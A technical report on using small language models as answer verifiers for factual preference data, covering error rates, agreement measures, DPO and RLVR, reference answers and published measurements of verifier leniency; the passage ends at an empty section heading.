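# Weaker language models as answer verifiers, and the preference data they produce

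## What an answer verifier does and how its verdicts become preference data

An answer verifier is a language model or program that decides whether a response to a question is correct. Developers need many such verdicts because a common way to make a language model more factual is to collect pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, and train the model to favour the right one. Checking facts by hand is slow and expensive, and *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) was an early attempt to rank responses without human labels. When a question has a short, known answer, a small, cheap model seems sufficient, since it only has to compare the response with that answer. A frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, costs more per verdict. The choice between them depends on how often the small model errs, whether it tends to accept wrong responses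 or reject right ones, and how its errors affect the model trained on its verdicts.

The policy is the model that writes the responses and will be trained. The reference answer is the known answer, and the verdict is the verifier's decision to accept or reject a response.

### One question through the pipeline

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presented SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions with one reference answer each. SimpleQA is a test set, but a training pipeline needs questions and answers in the same format. One of its questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst".

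Suppose a policy samples four responses to this question, which here are examples from Wei and colleagues: "Wout Weghorst", "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game", "Virgil van Dijk", and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst". The first two are correct. The third names the wrong player, and the fourth is wrong because it credits a second player with a goal.

The verifier grades one response at a time. The version of its prompt that Wei and colleagues printed opens with worked examples of each grade, then gives rules for awkward cases. The rules allow typos in a name, for example, and accept "San Francisco" when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California". The prompt then provides the question, the reference answer and the response, and instructs the verifier to return a single letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) still uses a shortened prompt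 with the same three inputs and letters.

The rules can be hard to apply. The SimpleQA prompt requires numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. If the reference is "120k", the verifier should round before comparing, accepting 115k and rejecting 113k. But the same prompt marks "1.75" correct for a height of 1.73 metres, which breaks this rule. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) includes the permitted range in the reference answer, so the verifier only has to check whether the number falls inside it.

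A pipeline that builds preference pairs needs two verdicts, so its designers have to decide how to handle non-answers. If they count non-answers as rejected, "I don't know" gets the same label as a wrong answer such as "Virgil van Dijk". If they leave non-answers out, the policy is never trained on a pair in which an admission of ignorance is the rejected response.

After the verifier has judged the responses, the pipeline forms preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, an accepted one marked chosen and a rejected one marked rejected. Correct verdicts on the four responses above allow four such pairs. If all four had received the same verdict, the pipeline could not form a pair, and the question would drop out of the training data.

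Published pipelines select preference pairs in different ways. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores each sentence of a response, takes a higher-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and discards pairs whose chosen response has no correct facts or whose rejected response has no incorrect ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) takes the pair with the widest gap in factual precision, but only if the two lengths differ by no more than about ten per cent. More factual responses tend to be shorter, so without this condition the policy could just learn to be brief. If a verifier only accepts or rejects responses, there is no gap by which to rank the pairs.

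The pipeline also turns the verifier's wrong verdicts into preference data. The verifier may accept the wrong answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" because it contains the right name, Weghorst. The pipeline may then pair it with "Virgil van Dijk", which the verifier rejected, and produce a tied pair, in which both responses are wrong. If the verifier also rejects the correct response, which includes the goal times, the pipeline can produce a reversed pair, in which the chosen response is wrong and the rejected one is correct.

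### Why comparing strings is not enough

A few lines of code could do the comparison with no language model at all. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, define the two usual tests. Exact match accepts a response that is identical to a reference answer, and "contains" accepts any response in which a reference answer occurs as a substring. Both ignore capital letters. Applied to the football question, with an invented misspelling added as a fifth response, they give this:

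| Response | Exact match | Contains | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | accept | accept | correct |
| Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game | reject | accept | correct |
| Virgil van Dijk | reject | reject | wrong |
| Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst | reject | accept | wrong |
| Wout Weghorts | reject | reject | correct |

Exact match rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence. A "contains" check accepts that answer, but it also accepts a wrong answer that happens to include the reference string. Both methods reject a correct answer if the matching text has a typo.

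Better string handling would recognize some correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. For example, a simple rule can match "September 8, 2010" with "8 September 2010", a pair given in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023). *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that is much harder to write a rule for. A model asked for a former name of Beijing correctly answers "Jicheng", but the reference answer is "Peking". The two strings have almost nothing in common, so recognizing that both are correct requires knowledge of the city's history. The need for such knowledge is the main argument for using a language model as the verifier.

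Someone still has to decide what counts as correct when a language model does the verifying. Kamalloo and colleagues treat both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as valid answers to the question of when the fiftieth star was added to the United States flag. Thakur and colleagues told their human annotators to mark "December" wrong where the reference answer is "December 20". The same verifier could make no mistakes under one convention and many under the other.

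### Weaker than what?

A verifier can be called weak because it is less capable than a frontier model, or because it is less capable than the policy whose answers it checks. A verifier that is weak in the second sense is also weak in the first. An eight-billion-parameter model that checks a three-billion-parameter policy is weak only in the first sense, and may well be more capable than the policy. Thakur and colleagues created the second situation by having small models such as Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B check answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

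The comparison with frontier models is mainly about how much reliability a developer gives up to save money. A more basic doubt arises when the verifier is weaker than the policy, because it may be unable to recognise a correct answer that it could not have given itself.

### Two error rates, and how accuracy hides them

A verifier's false positive rate, *a*, is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false negative rate, *b*, is the share of correct responses it rejects. Some papers use the complements instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, uses sensitivity, which is 1 − *b*, and specificity, which is 1 − *a*.

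Take an invented verifier and 1,000 responses, of which 900 are correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Wrong responses | 41 | 59 | 100 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The verifier gives the right verdict 891 + 59 = 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. It rejects 9 of the 900 correct answers, a false negative rate of 1%, and accepts 41 of the 100 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 41%. Accuracy is high despite the second rate because wrong answers make up only a tenth of the sample. A program that accepted every answer would score 90% on the same responses.

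Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, is similarly high at 891/932, or 95.6%. On harder questions, where the policy is right only 200 times in 1,000, the same verifier with *a* and *b* unchanged accepts 198 correct responses and 328 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 67% and precision to 37.6% solely because the mix of responses has changed, and most of the responses the verifier supplies as "chosen" are now wrong.

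Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend judging verifiers by a quantity that does not move with the mix. This is Youden's J:

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate, such as a program that accepts everything, has J = 0, and its verdicts carry no information about correctness. A negative J means the verifier accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones, so flipping its verdicts would improve them. Balanced accuracy, the measure in the paper's title, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks verifiers in the same order as J.

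J also has a direct reading. If a share *x* of the policy's responses is correct, the verifier accepts a share

$$y = (1-b)\,x + a\,(1-x) = a + Jx.$$

For the verifier above, *a* is 0.41 and J is 0.58, so when the policy improves by ten percentage points, the share of accepted responses rises by only 5.8 points. Someone who knows *a* and J can correct a benchmark score by solving the equation for *x*. This correction can't repair preference data after the fact, because it adjusts the average and leaves each individual verdict unchanged.

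A second invented verifier makes the choice concrete. It accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 6% of correct ones.

| | First verifier, 90% correct | First verifier, 20% correct | Second verifier, 90% correct | Second verifier, 20% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 41% | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| *b* | 1% | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| J | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 67.0% | 93.6% | 90.8% |
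| Precision | 95.6% | 37.6% | 98.8% | 70.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

On the easy questions, accuracy favours the first verifier. J favours the second by a wide margin, and the hard questions bear J out.

Still, J alone does not show how many errors end up on each side of the preference data. On the easy questions, the second verifier rejects 54 correct responses along with 90 wrong ones, so more than a third of the responses it rejects are correct. For the first verifier, that share is 9 in 68, or about 13%. Anyone who builds preference pairs therefore needs *a* and *b* separately, as well as the share of responses that are correct. Even *a* and *b* are averages over different kinds of responses. A verifier may, for example, reject every wrong name but accept most half-right lists. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends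 on a property of the response like this, and random if it does not.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The last row of the table belongs to a family of measures that many papers report in place of *a* and *b*. Raw agreement is the percentage of responses on which two raters, say a verifier and a human, give the same verdict. When most answers are correct, two raters who both say "correct" nearly all the time will agree often whatever they know. An agreement coefficient subtracts the agreement one would expect from chance:

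$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa computes $p_e$ from how often each rater gives each verdict. On the easy questions, 90% of the answers are correct and the first verifier accepts 93.2% of them all, so $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.932 + 0.1 × 0.068, or about 0.846, and kappa is 0.104/0.154, or 0.68. Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' rates instead. Thakur and colleagues prefer it because kappa adjusts for differences in how often the two raters accept, and those differences are part of what one wants to measure. The two coefficients are almost equal on the easy questions. On the hard ones, where the first verifier accepts far more answers than it should, kappa is 0.36 and pi is 0.29.

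*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that kappa is unstable when one category dominates, because $p_e$ approaches $p_o$ and small changes in either then change the coefficient a lot. With *a* and *b* fixed, the second verifier has a kappa of 0.84 if half the responses are correct, 0.70 if 90% are, and 0.56 if 95% are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because of this instability and reports raw agreement with two alternative coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. The table partly supports them, since on the easy questions kappa is nearly the same for two verifiers whose false positive rates are 41% and 10%. A coefficient is more informative than raw agreement, but predicting what a verifier will do to preference data requires *a* and *b*, which a reader cannot recover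 from the coefficient without the confusion table.

### How the policy learns from a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

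$x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected response (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given the prompt. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training and is unrelated to the reference answer. The shorthand $h(y)$ is positive when the policy gives $y$ a higher probability than the reference policy does. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

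At the start of training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both responses and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of "Wout Weghorst" while halving that of "Virgil van Dijk". The value inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. Rafailov and colleagues use the gradient to show that each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the opposite order.

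This weighting is harmful when a pair is reversed, with the correct response marked as rejected. If training has already moved the policy towards the correct response, the pair counts as one the policy has got wrong and receives extra weight. The loss includes only the order of the two responses, without the reference answer or any uncertainty in the verdict. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) restores some of that information by extending DPO with binary factuality labels, but a person or an automated system has to supply those labels too.

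Before DPO, developers usually trained a reward model, a language model that learns from preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. Its training loss has the same form as the one above, with the difference between the two scores inside $\sigma$. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make the policy produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that the best policy under this penalty determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Unlike a verifier, a reward model scores a response without a reference answer. If a verifier decided which response in each pair was preferred, its mistakes affect the policy through the reward model's scores.

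Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also does without preference pairs. The policy answers a question several times, the verifier checks each response, and its verdict is the reward, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and say the DeepSeek-R1 model made the approach popular. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts three responses out of four, each accepted one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the rejected one about −1.73, and the policy shifts towards the accepted responses and away from the rejected one. If it accepts all four, the policy learns nothing from the question in that round, just as the question would yield no preference pair. Preference pairs usually exist before training begins, and a developer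 can inspect or filter them, while in RLVR the verifier judges new responses from a policy that its earlier verdicts have already changed.

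## Why a reference answer lets a weak model check a stronger one

A verifier that is weaker than the policy will often be unable to answer the questions it has to check. Without a reference answer, it must judge whether a response is true, which it can hardly do for a factual question it can't answer. A reference answer reduces the task to judging whether two short texts mean the same thing in the context of the question, which mostly takes reading comprehension.

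*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) formally distinguishes judging from matching. Let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of correct answers to a question $Q$. Judging a response $R$ means deciding whether $R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$, while matching means deciding whether $R \equiv r$ given $Q$, where $r$ is the reference answer.

The prompts for the two tasks differ. A judging prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) gives the verifier a maths problem and a solution, and tells it to analyse the problem and decide whether the solution is correct. A matching prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds the reference answer, defines a correct answer as one equivalent to the reference, and forbids the use of external knowledge. According to *SAGE* (2025), a verifier without a reference depends on the knowledge in its own weights for facts, however good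 the prompt is.

If a question has only one correct answer, a model that can answer it can also judge responses to it by comparing them with its own answer. A model that cannot answer the question can compare the responses with a reference answer instead.

### How much a reference helps

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 200 questions. Forty came from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations for comparing chat models, and the other 160 were new questions on business and finance. Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered every question, giving 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees used a human-written solution to mark each response as correct, incorrect or not sure. A single wrong part made the whole response incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the responses on which the analysts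 reached no clear majority, leaving 1,036.

Five of the six models then served as verifiers, all except Gemma, which did not follow the output format. Each graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the verifier and the analysts, first on all questions and then only on those the verifier had answered wrongly.

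| Verifier | All: none | All: own | All: human | Wrong: none | Wrong: own | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

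On the questions GPT-4o could not answer correctly, its own answer was almost useless as a reference. A human reference raised GPT-4o's agreement on those questions from 0.21 to 0.67, about the same as on the whole set.

The overall figures without a reference are also somewhat inflated. GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.46 on the questions it answered correctly, so its overall kappa of 0.48 is higher than the figure for either the questions it got right or the ones it got wrong. This can happen when most responses are right in one group and wrong in the other, because telling easy questions from hard ones then raises the overall kappa. That ability doesn't help someone building preference pairs, because each pair compares responses to the same question.

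Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references, higher than the 0.52 GPT-4o scored with references it had written itself. The small model trailed GPT-4o by 0.23 when neither had a reference, but by only 0.05 when both had human references.

This result did not hold in a second test, in which the verifier saw a correct and a wrong response side by side and picked the better one. Qwen with human references scored 0.56, while GPT-4o with references it wrote itself scored 0.64. When both had human references, GPT-4o scored 0.85 to Qwen's 0.56, a gap about as wide as the one without references (0.47 to 0.17). Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a changed choice as a tie, which may have lowered the smaller model's score considerably. A developer with a small verifier therefore has some reason to collect a separate verdict on each response and form the pairs afterwards.

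Even with a good reference, the language model is still needed. In the side-by-side test, Krumdick and colleagues also tried choosing the response most similar to the human reference. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, reached a kappa of 0.26, and the best text-embedding model reached 0.38. The weakest language model, given the same references, reached 0.50.

These were mostly multi-step calculations with worked solutions, which are harder to compare than names or dates. The figures also pool responses from all six models, so they do not separately measure how well a small verifier checks a stronger policy.

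### Small models that match, large models that judge

Chandak and colleagues tested that case more directly. They first took Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program could determine which responses were correct. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, agreed with the program's verdicts at a Scott's pi of 0.72. With the reference, it reached 0.98. Qwen3-1.7B, less than a quarter of the size of the model it was checking, reached 0.97 with the reference.

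On MATH, a developer does not need a language model to check answers, because the program already does that. Two multiple-choice benchmarks with answers in ordinary language provide more useful evidence. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions from many subjects. Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the questions and used the correct option as the reference answer.

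Without their options, many multiple-choice questions can't be answered or have several acceptable answers. For MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 rated how well each question could be answered on its own. About 5,500 passed, and the researchers sampled 800 across subjects. Two researchers then graded responses from four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They also rated each question from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough and whether it had a single correct answer. They kept only the questions that both rated 4 or higher on both counts, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

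On these questions, Qwen3-4B given the reference answer agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other. For larger DeepSeek and Llama models given the reference, agreement with humans fell within the range of human agreement, and every model without it did worse. So a four-billion-parameter model was checking responses from far stronger models with little extra compute and few mistakes by human standards.

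The human grades used as the standard also relied on the reference answers. The questions were too specialised for the two researchers to grade from their own knowledge, so they compared each response with the reference, using web searches and calculators to help. If a reference had been wrong, the humans and the models that matched responses to it would probably have made the same mistake, and the study would have counted this as agreement. A model that noticed the error and graded correctly would have scored lower. The study therefore shows only that small models match responses to references about as well as people do.

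It also shows that when DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false positives, meaning they accepted wrong answers. This may explain a result in *From Text to Voice* (2026), a study of models that call software tools. All three models tested got higher scores from verifiers that did not see the correct tool call than from verifiers that did. The paper suggests that verifiers with the reference may penalise harmless deviations from it. But verifiers without it may equally have let real errors through, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

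### Questions with more than one right answer

The filtering was necessary because comparing an answer with the reference can replace judging its correctness only if every correct answer is equivalent to the reference. In the earlier Beijing example, "Jicheng" is correct but is not a paraphrase of the reference, "Peking". A verifier that follows an instruction to ignore external knowledge should reject it, and even without that instruction, a small model may not know enough to accept it.

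A question with several valid answers can be kept by listing them all as references, if the list is short. It can also be dropped, but dropping such questions changes the mix of subjects. In MMLU-Pro, the filtering sharply reduced the number of questions in law, psychology and history. A pipeline that filters its training questions like this would produce preference data mainly about subjects with numerical or otherwise unique answers. SimpleQA avoids the problem because its questions were written to have a single, indisputable answer.

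For some tasks, matching a response to a reference is harder than judging it directly. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for a graph (a network of points and links) in which the shortest path between two points has a given length. Checking a response directly is easy, since standard algorithms find shortest paths quickly. But many different graphs satisfy the request, so matching would need a reference for every valid graph and a test of whether the response has the same structure as any of them. That test is the graph isomorphism problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in all cases. (Chandak and colleagues call it NP-hard, which has not been proven.) Mathematical proofs are similar, since two valid proofs of one theorem may have little in common. Short factual questions seldom raise this difficulty.

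### When the reference is wrong

A verifier that relies on a reference inherits any errors in it. MT-Bench came with references generated by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent. One problem asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but an arithmetic error in the reference leads to an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line.

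To test how errors in the reference affect grading, Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had confirmed them. The difference was not statistically significant, so a correct reference seems to work about equally well whether a person or a model wrote it. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a random reference from another question, and 0.21 with a human reference edited to contain a mistake, which makes a subtly wrong reference considerably worse than none.

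Wrong references mostly increase false negatives. The second invented verifier from the previous section accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 6% of correct ones. If 5% of the references are wrong, the verifier rejects about 90% of correct responses to those questions because they don't match the reference. Its overall false negative rate becomes 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 90%, or 10.2%. The false positive rate rises only if the policy makes the same mistake as the reference, which is more likely when similar models produced the response and the reference. A stronger verifier doesn't prevent these errors if it follows the reference faithfully.

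Verifiers do not always follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced true reference answers with false ones and tested whether verifiers would grade against the new reference. Where the true answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, a random replacement was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and a plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. A response naming the replacement then counts as correct and a response naming Buffon as wrong. Half of the responses matched the reference and half did not, so accuracy here is balanced accuracy and converts directly into J. These are the results with random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions:

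| Verifier | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | J, false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | −0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | −0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 0.91 |

Llama and Qwen 2.5 had a negative J, which means they graded more from their own knowledge than from the reference. The drops were smaller when the replacement was plausible, and when the question was about fast-changing facts, which models presumably know less well.

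Lee and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not solve the problem, and in some families the larger model was worse. Qwen 2.5 32B lost more accuracy than the 7B version, perhaps because it had more knowledge that could conflict with the reference. But the failure is not universal. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost much less accuracy than the ordinary one. Prompting helped less. A stricter instruction cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

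In a carefully built dataset most references are true, so when a verifier's belief conflicts with the reference, the verifier is usually wrong. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a verifier's own answer differed from the true reference, and had it grade once against that reference and once against its own answer. Its accuracy was nearly the same both times. They use this result to argue that conflict with prior knowledge causes the failures. The result also suggests that a verifier can defer to a true reference even when it would have answered differently, which a weak verifier often has to do.

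### Recognising a fact without being able to produce it

All of this assumes that a reference answer is available. Without one, a weak verifier might still manage if recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this gap between generation and verification in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences expressing them. At each stage they tested whether a model could produce the answer, accept it when proposed, and reject a false one.

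In every model, the ability to verify answers developed before the ability to produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on changed answers. The models switched to producing the new answers but still accepted the old ones. The training sentences contained no statement that the old answers no longer held. A verifier without a reference can therefore accept outdated responses as correct.

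Frontier models can also help verify real facts that they often can't recall. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, so *a* was 12%, *b* was 20% and J was 0.68. If its errors were independent and it checked one right and one wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time.

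This can be reconciled with GPT-4o's kappa of 0.21 on questions it had answered wrongly. That is still above chance, and Krumdick and colleagues' questions mostly needed calculation, so seeing a proposed answer wouldn't help a model remember the right one. Chandak and colleagues found that models verified and generated answers about equally well on MMLU-Pro and MATH, and that smaller models were worse at verifying. But their test was strict, because a model passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. With ten options, a model that judged each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 60% of the questions.

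Davidson and colleagues' results are less encouraging for small verifiers. Verification also needs a minimum of exposure to a fact in training, and a small model cannot store everything. The smaller, distilled versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones, which raises the false positive rate. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest in its family, declined to answer most questions on thinly covered facts but still judged answers to them. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve overall verification.

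Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. In a test on weekly music charts, the models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A policy's wrong answers also tend to be plausible, so testing a verifier on random wrong answers will overstate how well it catches the policy's errors. Davidson and colleagues gave a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reference answers to use for scoring.

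### Search results in place of a reference

A verifier without a reference can also look for evidence. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a system that splits a response into single facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and checks it by web search. A language model then uses the findings to pick the better of two responses. The researchers tested the system on pairs of long factual responses that GPT-4o-mini had written, after inserting errors into one response in each pair.

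With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the response without inserted errors 63% of the time without the search system and 81% with it. With a more elaborate prompt that had GPT-4o write its own response first, among other things, it reached 78% without search and only 80% with it. A better prompt alone therefore gave most of the improvement that search had seemed to provide. Human annotators were right about 77% of the time when they did not declare a tie. The gains from search were larger for the older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, which fits the idea that evidence helps most when the verifier itself knows little.

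Other tools had mixed results. Running the code in programming responses raised accuracy from 38% to 72% with the elaborate prompt. On hard maths problems, the same prompt without tools did better than every version with tools. Search consistently improved results on short factual answers, the closest case to the questions in this report, but the baselines were already so accurate that they left little room for improvement.

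Search results are also a less dependable kind of reference. They may be irrelevant, outdated or wrong, and in Findeis and colleagues' system the language model that reads them is the only check on them. The researchers examined 30 of the system's failures, and in 18 the verifier chose wrongly both with and without tools. Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they note that a model choosing among conflicting candidates must still verify what it retrieves.

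Searching for every response is also wasteful when a policy has answered the same question many times. A developer could search once per question, have a stronger model or a person determine the correct answer, and have the small verifier compare every response with it. Krumdick and colleagues' result with confirmed GPT-4o answers supports this approach, provided that someone confirms the reference answers.

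## How accurately small models check factual answers

The simplest small verifier is a general-purpose model prompted without special training. In 2024 measurements, many such models accepted far too many wrong answers, even when given a correct reference answer. Newer models do much better, but there is less evidence on them, and it mostly covers overall agreement without giving *a* and *b*.

### Leniency in the models of 2024

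Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer 400 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Eleven language models then graded the 3,600 responses against lists of accepted answers, replying only "correct" or "incorrect". The study compared these grades with a human verdict on each response. In a separate check on 1,200 responses, three people agreed with the majority verdict among them 98.5% of the time on average, so there was little room for differences of opinion about which responses were correct.

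GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters came closest to the human verdicts, with a Scott's pi of 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.96 among the human judges. Llama 3 8B agreed with the human verdict on well over 80% of responses, but its pi was only 0.59. It accepted 83% of all responses, while people accepted just under 70%. For responses from the chat version of Llama 2 13B, it also accepted 83%, while people accepted 56.5%.

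The gap between these acceptance rates sets a lower bound on the verifier's false positive rate. Llama 3 8B accepted 13.25 percentage points more responses than it should have, and 30.25% of all responses were wrong, so it must have accepted at least 13.25/30.25, or 44%, of the wrong responses. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 33% for Mistral 7B and 50% for Llama 2 7B.

For some verifiers, both error rates can be estimated. Thakur and colleagues model a verifier as giving the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guessing, with probability $P_+$ of accepting. Such a verifier makes errors only when it guesses, so

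$$a = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad b = (1-P_c)(1-P_+), \qquad J = P_c.$$

Llama 3.1 8B had a $P_c$ of 0.77 and a $P_+$ of 0.82, which gives an *a* of 19% and a *b* of 4%. For this model, Llama 2 13B and the larger verifiers, the estimates roughly reproduce the share of responses each accepted. They fail for several of the other small models. For Mistral 7B, the estimated *a* is 26%, below the floor of 33%.

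$P_+$ was well above one half for every general-purpose verifier, so these models tended to accept when they were unsure. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest value, 0.69, and was the only one to accept fewer responses overall than the people did.

The "contains" check had a pi of 0.64, close to Mistral 7B's 0.66. But it accepted only 55% of responses, so it rejected at least 21% of the correct ones, while Mistral 7B had the opposite bias. Both methods still ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, because each method's bias shifted all the models' scores in the same direction. Such rankings are useful for a leaderboard, but preference pairs depend on the verdicts on individual responses.

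Gemma 2B, the smallest verifier, accepted too many responses from one model and too few from another. The base version of Llama 2 7B was correct in 62.5% of its responses, but Gemma 2B accepted 80% of them. The chat version of Llama 2 13B was correct in 56.5%, but Gemma 2B accepted only 41%. It therefore accepted at least 46% of the first model's wrong responses and rejected at least 27% of the second model's correct ones.

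Some verifiers also failed tests that require almost no understanding. Many rejected some responses that Thakur and colleagues had copied word for word from the reference answers. When every response was "Yes" or "Sure", some verifiers accepted a significant number, notably Llama 2 70B. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a verifier given an unrelated word may grade one of the reference answers instead, but they did not test this. Developers can run the same tests on any verifier without human labels, because the correct verdicts are known in advance.

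### Newer measurements

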